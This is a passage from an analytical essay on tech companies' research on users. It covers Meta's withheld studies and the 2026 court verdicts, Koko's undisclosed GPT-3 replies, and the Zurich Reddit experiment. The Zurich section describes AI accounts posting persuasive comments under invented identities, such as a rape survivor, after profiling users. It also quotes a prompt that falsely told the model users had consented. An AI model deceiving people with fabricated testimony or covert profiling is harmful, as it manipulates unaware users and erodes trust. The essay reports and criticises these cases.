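They looked for years in which each author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or published with one of their employees. They used a public database of scholarly papers and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. An article counted as tied if at least one author had a connection recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, which cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at PNAS and five at *Science*.

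- 49% of the articles had a tie that should have been disclosed.
- 20% had a tie that a reader could find anywhere in the article.
- 13% declared one as a competing interest.
- 8%, or about 24 articles, had a company employee among the authors.

The 49% is a broad measure. A tie held by one author out of thirty is enough for an article to count, and funding from Google counts even if the article is about Facebook. A tie does not mean that a company influenced the result. The method also misses many ties, since public records revealed only 14% of the years of company funding that journal editors listed on their CVs. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, writes that academics who work with tech companies asked the team to tone the research down and said that their friends at Meta were good people.

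Two of the findings bear on the 2014 warning. The first is that the share of articles with industry ties rose from 2020. It should have fallen if companies had withdrawn from public research after the outcry. But a tie can be a professor's grant from Facebook, so ties could become more common even as Facebook published fewer of its own experiments. Larger teams would also raise the share, since each extra author is another chance of a tie.

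Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the articles into five subject groups by the works they cited. Industry ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines. They were scarce in research on how platforms themselves operate, which one would expect to reveal the most about the effects of a company's own design.

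Together, the two findings suggest that companies changed their research topics more than they stopped publishing. The research they supported shifted toward what users do wrong and away from what the product does to users. A recent arrangement between Meta and the Center for Open Science fits this pattern. Four teams will get data on teenagers' use of Meta's platform, but according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 paper, the teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw.

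None of this shows that the 2014 controversy was the cause. The rise in industry ties began six years later, after the 2016 election and its scandals had made misinformation an urgent topic. Research on how platforms work may have few industry ties because much of it can use public posts without a company's help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cannot tell whether company money changes which topics scientists study or goes to scientists already studying those topics. Their analysis does not compare topics before and after 2014, so companies may have avoided research on their own design all along. It also leaves out computer science conferences, where Facebook published its 2012 experiment with shared links.

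### The missing count

Settling the matter would require knowing how many experiments on feelings, beliefs and behaviour each company ran every year, and how many it published. Suppose a company published four studies of mood or voting a year before 2014 and one a year afterwards. It could have run forty such experiments a year throughout and become more secretive, or it could have cut them from forty to ten, still published one in ten, and mostly stopped doing the research. The published papers would look the same in either case, and the *Nature* column had warned of both outcomes.

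Companies release totals of the experiments they run, but these do not separate tests of a new button from tests of people's moods, and no public count that does so appears to exist. The totals run to tens of thousands a year, so the 24 or so articles with company authors would be a very small fraction of them even if companies had not become more secretive. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no paper in which Facebook reported that a measure against hate speech had failed or backfired, although the company had published a success. It seems unlikely that every measure it tried worked.

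One proposal is for journals to require independent ethical approval for all company research on people, perhaps along with public registration of each study before it begins. Outsiders could then see what share of the registered studies were never published. But the register would include only studies that a company hoped to publish from the start, so it would miss tests like LinkedIn's, which became research only after they were run.

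Facebook may already hold better data, since its enhanced review should have left records of which sensitive studies its staff proposed and which the reviewers approved. Comparing those records with its published papers year by year would give a publication rate for the research that matters most here. The rate would be harder to calculate for the years before the outcry, because someone would have to reconstruct the records from experiment logs.

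## 2020 to 2026: internal findings of harm, leaks and court cases

The 2014 *Nature* column predicted that anger at how a study was done would make companies secretive. Companies have at least two other reasons to keep research to themselves. People may be angry at what a study found, even if the company ran it properly, and a court may treat the findings as proof that the company knew its product was harmful.

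Each of these reasons would lead a company to behave differently. If it feared criticism of its methods, it would conceal experiments on people who hadn't agreed to them, but it could publish surveys and studies of volunteers whatever the results. If it feared its findings, it would see the results before deciding whether to publish. If it feared lawsuits, its lawyers would get involved early, check the wording of reports and steer researchers away from questions whose answers could create legal duties. Most of the evidence about Meta's reasons comes from former employees and from lawyers suing the company, so it is detailed but one-sided.

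### Project Mercury

In late 2019, researchers at Facebook designed a deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, to find out how the company's apps affect people's lives. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using the apps. The survey firm Nielsen would help them measure political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and everyday social contact, using surveys, the apps' own logs and data from participants' phones. The team thought its design was much better than those of outside studies.

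The public learned about Meta's pilot tests for a larger study from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts that are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. According to the brief, a company presentation from September 2020 reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project, explaining internally that the media's treatment of the company had biased the participants' answers.

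Some employees were not convinced. Nick Clegg, who later presented the election studies as reassuring news about Meta, asked whether the effect could really be "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third asked how it would look "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak", and compared this to tobacco companies knowing that cigarettes were harmful and not disclosing it.

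All of this is the plaintiffs' account, based on quotes they chose from documents that were not public when they filed the brief. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Meta also asked the court to strike the documents, though Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

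The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the Senate. In December 2020 the company answered "No" to two written questions about whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The Mercury pilot doesn't prove that this was a lie, since nothing in the brief suggests that researchers analyzed teenage girls separately. But the senators had asked only about a correlation, and the company could have found out whether there was one. In 2018 Facebook's researchers had matched survey answers from 20,000 users to a month of their activity, and calculating a correlation takes little more than that.

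### What the participants expected

Meta's explanation describes a real problem. In a good drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so their expectations affect both groups equally. But people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Suppose quitting raises mood by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and participants who have read that Facebook is bad for them report another 3 points because they expect to feel better. The experiment will show a gain of 5 points. Random assignment can't separate the 2 from the 3, because the expectation comes with the treatment.

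Researchers can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. They can ask people beforehand how they expect to feel, then check whether those who expected no benefit improved too. They can have the comparison group give up a different app, so that both groups feel they are doing something healthy. They can also rely more on behaviour, such as late-night phone use, and less on how people say they feel. Mercury's plan already included data from phones. Pilots are meant to find flaws like this one, so the flaw was a better reason to change the main study than to cancel it.

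The order of events also counts against Meta. Participants' expectations are a weakness of every deactivation study, and the team presumably knew that when it called its design better than everyone else's. If people had felt no better after quitting, despite the bad press, Meta would have had an unusually strong result in its favour. It seems unlikely that the company would then have cancelled the project over participants' expectations.

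Still, a one-week pilot is weak evidence of harm. The brief doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the effect may have been tiny or partly due to chance.

### The study that Meta had agreed to publish

That same autumn, Meta ran a very similar experiment with outside academics as part of the 2020 election project. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The improvement for people who left Instagram, measured the same way, was 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the population past about 2% of other people. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram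 effect from women under 25, though these patterns came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up flukes.

The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and eight of its 27 authors worked at Meta, according to the magazine Reason (2025). People on X called the results shocking, while Reason saw little evidence that social media hurts its users. The average effect was small, but the French deactivation experiment in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also found that using Facebook lowers well-being.

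| | Project Mercury | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled publication | Meta | Outside academics |
| Time away | One week in the pilot, a month planned | Six weeks, against one week for the comparison group |
| Result | People felt better; the brief gives no size | People felt slightly better |
| Outcome | Meta stopped it after the pilot | Working paper in April 2025 |

In the election study, too, participants' expectations could have affected the results. The comparison group had also tried quitting, but by the end its members had been free to return for five weeks, while the other participants were still away and knew it. The results were published despite this flaw, after Meta had given academics the final say over the text.

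This is probably the closest to a fair comparison in the history of company influence research. The two studies match in company, year, basic intervention and direction of results, but differ in their agreements about publication. This suggests that a promise made before anyone knows the results can overcome a company's reluctance to publish bad news. But it is only one pair of studies. Researchers everywhere leave pilots unpublished, and Meta may have seen little point in paying for Mercury once a larger study was under way, although the brief quotes no document that gives this reason. The comparison also can't show what Meta would have done with a pilot that made Facebook look good.

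Fear of repeating the 2014 scandal probably explains little about Meta's handling of Mercury. Mercury's researchers asked people to stop using Facebook, so participants could hardly complain later that they hadn't known about the experiment. Meta was also willing to let academics publish a study of emotions with nearly the same design. If the brief's account is right, Meta feared Mercury's findings, and perhaps the courts as well, since the tobacco companies' concealment also cost them dearly in lawsuits.

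### The Haugen disclosures

The leak came a year later, in 2021, though it exposed other studies. Frances Haugen, who had worked in the Facebook division that deals with harmful content and abuse, called Integrity, gave Congress and the press internal documents, including research from 2019 on how teenagers felt about Instagram. According to the school districts' brief, one in five teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. 41% of those who had felt unattractive and 6% of those who had wanted to kill themselves said the feeling started on Instagram.

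These figures are weaker evidence of harm than an experiment would provide, because the teenagers were guessing at the causes of their own feelings. The method carried very little risk, since Facebook had only asked young people questions. People were outraged by the answers and because the company had kept them to itself.

According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, Mark Zuckerberg responded with a 1,300-word statement that defended the company's research teams and its openness, and said that several of the claims against it didn't make sense. Meta also released the leaked slides with its own annotations. The brief quotes the researchers, who were furious. One wrote that "they're absolutely throwing us under the bus", and another testified that the annotations made the work sound like guesswork. A researcher who sees this happen may well write the next report more cautiously,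 even if nobody tells them to.

The brief also describes a kind of withholding that counting published papers would not reveal. In the 2018 survey of 20,000 American users, 3.1% had severe "problematic use", meaning roughly that they felt unable to control their use and that it damaged their sleep, relationships or work. Another 55% had a mild form. Meta published only the 3.1%, as an "upper bound". The next year, with revised questions and 42,000 participants in several countries, it arrived at 12.5%, and the plaintiffs say it never published that figure. Meta could reasonably argue that mild cases shouldn't count, and the two surveys are not strictly comparable. But someone who read only the published paper would have seen a figure a quarter the size of the company's newer one.

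### Limits on sensitive research

Meta tightened access to its internal research soon after the leak. In November 2021, The Verge (2021) reported that the company was making internal discussion groups private, and Meta confirmed the change. Employees pointed out that the new system wouldn't have stopped Haugen, because it gave everyone in the Integrity division automatic access to that division's groups. According to whistleblowers' claims described in *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025), Meta also changed its policies on researching sensitive topics such as politics, children, gender, race and harassment six weeks after the leak.

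By September 2025, six current and former Meta employees had shared concerns with Congress. According to The Hill, they described a "vast and negative change" since 2021 and accused the company of restricting and doctoring research to avoid legal liability. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied safety in Meta's virtual reality products.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a system at Meta in which researchers on sensitive subjects had to show their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer at every stage. One of Sattizahn's studies found that 44% of VR users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. The most common harm was rudeness, but 14% of users reported physical sexual advances. The harm caused stress or anxiety for about twice the share of women as of men. Sattizahn says Meta then demanded reports that presented the harm as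 industry-wide, and removed the questions about psychological harm from the research because it considered that data too "risky" to have.

Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, gives a similar account, in which lawyers rejected topics, edited survey questions, took information out of reports and decided who could read them. Meta denies this. It told The Washington Post that lawyers only give advice and never edit results, and that research leaders choose the studies. Stone added that the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Savage answered that Meta can approve a study and then never run it.

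Savage's example was Project Horton, a plan to study how Meta could establish VR users' real ages. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) says the approved budget was $1 million. Meta says its research leaders dropped Horton because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that Meta had released the parental tools before it approved the study, and that children can easily enter a false date. US children's privacy law gives a company extra duties when it knows that a user is under 13. Reliable data on ages could therefore have brought Meta expensive new duties, which gave it a reason not to want the data, though this doesn't prove why it cancelled the project.

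A dispute over research in Germany is harder to judge. Researchers interviewing a mother and her elder son heard that a younger child also used VR and had received sexual demands. Sattizahn says Meta ordered the evidence erased. Meta says any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws on children's data. Savage argues that those laws didn't apply, because the mother had consented and the child wasn't the person answering. European law does protect information about a child provided by somebody else, so Meta's explanation has some basis. But a law that requires a company to delete a recording might still let it report, anonymously, that children were meeting strangers who demanded sex acts.

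Tech Oversight also says that lawyers told researchers to avoid words like "illegal" and to run sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege. The privilege generally lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice from an opponent, though a court may refuse to apply it to ordinary product research. These precautions could help Meta in a lawsuit, but they wouldn't reassure users who disliked being studied.

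The clearest evidence of Meta's reasons is its internal explanation of the new rules, which Savage quotes from the Post in written answers. Meta wrote that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against "the risks that naturally stem from conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". Meta says the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions. Savage recalls managers saying the changes would protect researchers if their work leaked, and lawyers saying they would "mitigate risk" to Meta. The quoted passage fits Savage's account better, because it is about the risks of doing and sharing research, which points to liability and leaks more than to concern for participants.

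Even so, Meta kept studying its effects on young people. The brief describes a 2023 study of 4,000 American teenagers, which began after senior leaders resolved a legal dispute about it. In early results, 37% of the teenagers reported what Meta called low "attentiveness" on Instagram, meaning unintended or habitual use. One employee disliked the project's catchy acronym, MYST, because it would make things sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". The plaintiffs say Meta has never disclosed the results. A review board would probably have had little trouble approving this study, as with Mercury.

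### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta within a day of each other. One of them, in New Mexico, found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram, and set a penalty of $375 million (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The jurors decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation (CBS News, *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*, 2026).

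The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a woman, then aged 20, who said her social media addiction dated from childhood. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the plaintiffs concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. In such a case, research on how a platform's design affects users can be valuable evidence. Papers in leading journals on how platforms operate have also had unusually few industry ties.

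Internal research helped both sets of plaintiffs. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president who testified in both trials, told CNBC that the company's own findings seemed to contradict its public portrayal of itself. Juries don't explain their decisions, so nobody can tell how much the research influenced them. In a deception case, such research can show that a company's public statements contradicted what it knew, and in a negligence case, it can show that the company could have foreseen the harm.

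Neither case is over. In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed on 7 July. YouTube has also appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen expected the companies to argue that Section 230 should have protected them.

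Meta has said it will also appeal in New Mexico, where the judge ordered it in August to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people. Sinkewicz (2026), in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, reports that the order also requires new safety measures for teenagers over a five-year period. In October, a separate New Mexico case led to a $25 billion order against Meta for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

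### Whether lawsuits discourage research

Sums like these change the incentives of the hypothetical company deciding whether to publish a study of its users' moods. Suppose the study has a 20% chance of finding harm. If the company publishes a finding of harm, lawsuits and bad press cost it 100. If it withholds the finding, there is a 50% chance that a court or a leak exposes it, which would cost the company 200.

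| Option | Gain | Expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and publish | 12 | 20% of 100 = 20 | -8 |
| Study and withhold | 10 | 20% × 50% of 200 = 20 | -10 |
| Don't study | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy is now the company's worst choice, and not looking for harm has replaced openness as its best. It would publish only if a published finding of harm cost it less than 60. The table assumes that ignorance costs nothing. That may be wrong, because negligence also depends on what a company should have known, and jurors may think badly of one that avoided finding out.

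Boland's account suggests that Meta looks for harm somewhat less than it used to. According to the news site TechDefused, Boland said that the company's research teams once worked with relative freedom but seemingly no longer do. Boland is a critic of Meta who no longer works there, so this is weak evidence about the company today, but it agrees with what Savage and Sattizahn describe. Vanian raises the same worry about AI companies that now employ people to study how their products affect users.

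These verdicts can't have caused the limits, because Meta stopped Mercury in 2020 and tightened its rules in 2021, years before either jury met. Fear of future cases may have played a part. According to Savage's answers, one researcher believed a lawyer had told him to avoid data that could "implicate the company in future engagements with regulators", which Meta says is inaccurate. But the immediate trigger in 2021 was a leak. And in 2023, when the school districts' litigation was already under way, Meta was still surveying thousands of teenagers.

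Even if lawsuits discourage some internal research, they have also made some of it public. The public knows about Project Mercury because the districts' lawyers could demand internal documents. Neither Facebook's internal review nor any journal would have revealed it. National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* points out that such documents can show which risks a company knew about, for how long, and whether its leaders acted. So far, the courts have probably revealed more of Meta's research than they have prevented, although there would be no record of research that nobody dared to propose.

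Courts can only uncover what somebody wrote down, and much of what the plaintiffs found dates from before 2021, when Meta's researchers wrote more freely. Sattizahn says Meta had recordings and notes destroyed, leaving some findings only in the researchers' memories. If companies respond to the verdicts by putting less in writing, future plaintiffs will find less evidence, even if the products do as much harm.

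## 2023 to 2025: AI-written messages tested on people who did not know

On 6 January 2023, Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko, the nonprofit mental health service he co-founded, had used AI to help support about 4,000 people. Koko passes short messages from people in distress to other users, who write back. For a few days in October 2022, it let those helpers ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft the reply, which they could edit, send or discard. The test covered some 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Morris wrote that people rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half.

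The uproar began with another sentence in the thread, that the messages stopped working "once people learned" a machine had helped write them. Readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from people asking for help and told them later. Morris said he had meant himself and his team, who had learned to recognise the drafts' formulaic style. He said that users were told about the bot when they joined, and that each AI-assisted message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

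Koko's users may have only half known that AI helped write the messages they received. They already dealt with a scripted bot at every step, so its name on a message didn't necessarily tell them that a language model had written part of it. Koko's introduction on the chat service Discord also promised to connect them with "real people who truly get you", according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). The journalist Ian Graber-Stiehl reports that even the helpers, who saw each draft introduced as a robot's idea, did not know that GPT-3 had written it.

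No review board had looked at the test. Morris told Vice that it would have been exempt from the usual consent requirements, partly because Koko collected no identifying information and partly because it did not plan to publish the results. The second reason is wrong, since publication doesn't determine what counts as research under the Common Rule, which probably didn't apply to Koko anyway. But it shows that someone running experiments on people in distress believed that not publishing reduced his obligations to them.

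Morris had gone on Twitter to be open about the technology, but he told Gizmodo, "I shouldn't have tried discussing it on Twitter." This is close to what the 2014 *Nature* column had predicted. Morris also wanted a wider discussion within the industry, though, so he may have regretted the choice of Twitter more than the disclosure. He had already withdrawn the feature because it "felt kind of sterile". After the uproar, he wrote that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for later work, including approval by review boards. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished. Morris had announced Koko's failure voluntarily, and the response gave other founders little reason to do the same.

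Koko did publish other research. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes short self-help exercises that Koko's bot offered to people who searched the social network Tumblr for terms such as "self-harm". In another test in August and September 2022, Koko randomly gave 374 at-risk young adults either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. They consented only by accepting Koko's terms and privacy policy. Those who got the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later.

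Stony Brook University, whose researchers worked on both studies, did not count either as research on human subjects. For the hotline study, the university's side gave the reason Cornell had given in 2014, that its researchers only analysed data the company had collected. Even after the uproar, later in 2023, Morris defended the hotline study to reporters as perhaps the most important work of his career and said he would like to share it. But he had no plan to publish the GPT-3 test, so outsiders have little beyond his tweets and interviews to judge it by.

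### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

In a later experiment, from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, even partly, they award it a "delta". The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI is when people don't know they are dealing with it, as would be the case if a propagandist used it.

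*Can AI Change Your View*, an anonymous summary that the team wrote before the experiment ended, describes the procedure:

1. A language model selected new posts that it could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a model it had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
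3. The models wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

Many of the comments included an invented life story. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and described what a 22-year-old woman had done to him when he was 15. Another posed as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The team says that a person reviewed every comment, so someone must have read the rape survivor's story and judged it harmless.

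The team also wrote in the profiling model's instructions that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions.

### How persuasive the comments were

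The summary gives results for 478 posts. The ranges show how far chance alone could plausibly have shifted each figure.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised comments did better than those of 99% of the forum's regular commenters and 98% of its "experts", regulars who had earned at least 30 deltas. The team concluded that AI surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

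That is too strong. The team commented on 1,061 posts but left out 583 that were later deleted. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas, or 15%. If none of the deleted posts led to a delta, the rate across all 1,061 was under 7%. Particle.news' *University of Zurich Halts AI Study After Reddit Experiment Sparks Legal Action* gives a similarly low rate for the whole experiment, with 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%.

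Leaving out deleted posts is reasonable if the team did the same for human comments, but the summary doesn't make clear whether it did. Even 7% would be more than twice the human rate, so the AI probably beat the average commenter, though perhaps not by the factor of three to six the team reported.

The average commenter is also easy to beat. Many people reply quickly, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts partly answers this objection. The scoring also favored the human commenters in one respect, because it counted a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion below a comment. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI.

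A more serious problem is that the accounts could lie. An honest person who has never worked in a shelter can't claim to have seen something there. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go*, had a language model label 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission. The model labeled 43% as claiming some identity in the first person and 65% as appealing to personal experience. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of good arguments and false testimony. Nobody outside the team can separate the two, and the archive doesn't show which comments belonged to which condition.

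Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI-written comments cited outside sources and disagreed with the poster more often than human comments in earlier studies of the forum. The comparison is rough because those human comments came from other discussions. The forum's rules also require every direct reply to challenge the post, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

Two of the findings were less alarming than the coverage suggested. Personalisation raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, a difference that chance could easily produce. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics, among the most criticised parts of the study, seems to have gained the researchers almost nothing.

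The summary's other finding is that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, and it warns of bots blending into online communities. But Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the team started with 34 accounts and lost 21 of them within two weeks to "shadow bans", which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The bans don't prove that Reddit recognised the text as machine-written, since new accounts that post in bulk can look suspicious for other reasons, but they would have hindered a propagandist too.

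Finally, a delta records what someone was willing to say in public soon after an argument. The researchers couldn't tell whether those people still held the new view a week later.

### From ethical review to legal demands

The University of Zurich's arts and social sciences ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. It called this study "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told participants nothing during the experiment and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but they wrote in their summary that the committee had approved the study.

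After the review, the team also switched from the planned arguments based on people's values to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without going back to the committee, according to the moderators' public post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). A US review board could have stopped the study for this, but Zurich's committee could only give an opinion.

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it, as their protocol required. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators asked them not to publish, and the researchers refused. The moderators then complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including consulting online communities before experiments. But the university also said that the risks had been minimal, that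 it couldn't forbid publication, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum everything except the researchers' names. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers apologised more fully, agreed not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The Atlantic reported that one researcher had written to a colleague that the team was receiving "dozens of death threats".

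The university said the researchers made this decision on their own. They had refused for more than a month while only the moderators objected, then agreed within days of the public outcry and Reddit's legal demands. It's hard to believe they did so only because they had changed their minds about the ethics.

The university then distanced itself from the study, telling Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, since universities don't usually discipline people for work done after they have left. The canton's data protection commissioner had not yet opened a formal investigation, partly because she didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals. Marketplace's *Controversial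 Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit was doing more to check that users are human. Reddit had not made its legal demands public, and it is unclear whether it pursued them.

### The dispute over publication

The moderators argued that publishing would encourage other researchers to intrude on communities like theirs, and that losing a paper was a fair consequence of intruding. They also said that the experiment showed nothing new because others had already studied personalised arguments, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone there. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said the team was happy to help researchers who asked first.

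Other critics thought the harm went beyond the people who had received the comments. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. If the harm did extend that far, the university judged the risk too narrowly when it considered only whether individuals might suffer trauma. Casey Fiesler, one of the researchers who had analysed readers' reactions to the emotional contagion study, told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment felt much more personal.

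But withholding the paper doesn't undo what happened to the forum's users, and it leaves a striking claim that nobody else can check. The Atlantic, which did not defend the experiment, called this "its own sort of shame". Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ignoring such episodes means debating persuasive AI in the abstract while others keep deploying it.

A study whose participants had agreed to take part shows the value of being able to check results. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Problems with the paper's analysis later came to light, and the researchers gave the journal their raw data and corrected results. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal's notice says the corrected results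 match the original in direction, statistical significance and size. Nobody can check the Zurich study this way, though an outsider with the full data could probably settle the question of the deleted posts quickly.

The moderators' argument about deterrence is strong for academics, whose careers depend on publications, but it doesn't apply to a company or government that can use what it learns without publishing. The backlash also punished researchers for an experiment the moderators knew about only because the researchers had told them. If the researchers had kept quiet, they would probably have avoided the complaint, the legal demands and the threats. Another team could easily conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

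The university could have met most of both sides' concerns by depositing the anonymised results with an independent group while giving the researchers no credit for a paper. Something like this happened by accident. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the summary after the team took it offline, and Jaidka and Ahmed could study the comments from the released archive. The researchers remained anonymous and got no publication, but they kept the most useful data.

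The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) called the experiment plainly unethical, but said companies were probably running many more like it with even less oversight. It also claimed that companies had used earlier scandals, including Facebook's, as a reason to restrict outside researchers while continuing their own experiments on users. The coalition represents those researchers and gives no examples, so this is more an accusation than a finding. But if it's true, controversy also reduces what the public learns by giving companies an excuse to keep independent researchers out, an effect the 2014 column didn't mention.

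The Zurich case partly supports the column's warning. Outrage kept a finding about influence out of the journals. But the researchers were academics who had to disclose what they had done, and the outcry publicized far more of their results than companies usually release about their own tests.

### What studies with consent found

The researchers defended their secrecy by saying that "an unaware setting was necessary". They argued that people who have agreed to take part in a study behave differently from people who don't know anyone is trying to persuade them.

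Researchers can get people's consent without telling them everything, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people agreed to take part in text conversations, and software randomly matched them with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. A comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts. This is also the Zurich team's main claim, but these experimenters reached it without posting a false life story on a forum.

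Personal information made almost no difference in the Zurich experiment, but it mattered in an earlier randomised trial. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's summary of that trial, people who debated a language model that had personal information about them changed their views more than people who debated a human, and the model's advantage shrank when it lacked that information. The results may differ because the Reddit models had only guesses about users, or because the Zurich study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

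Researchers can test even harmful persuasion with participants' consent. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that what they read might be inaccurate. Everyone the AI had tried to convince went through a corrective debriefing before leaving. On Reddit, people who read the invented testimony were not told it was invented until the moderators posted about it, and some may never have seen that post.

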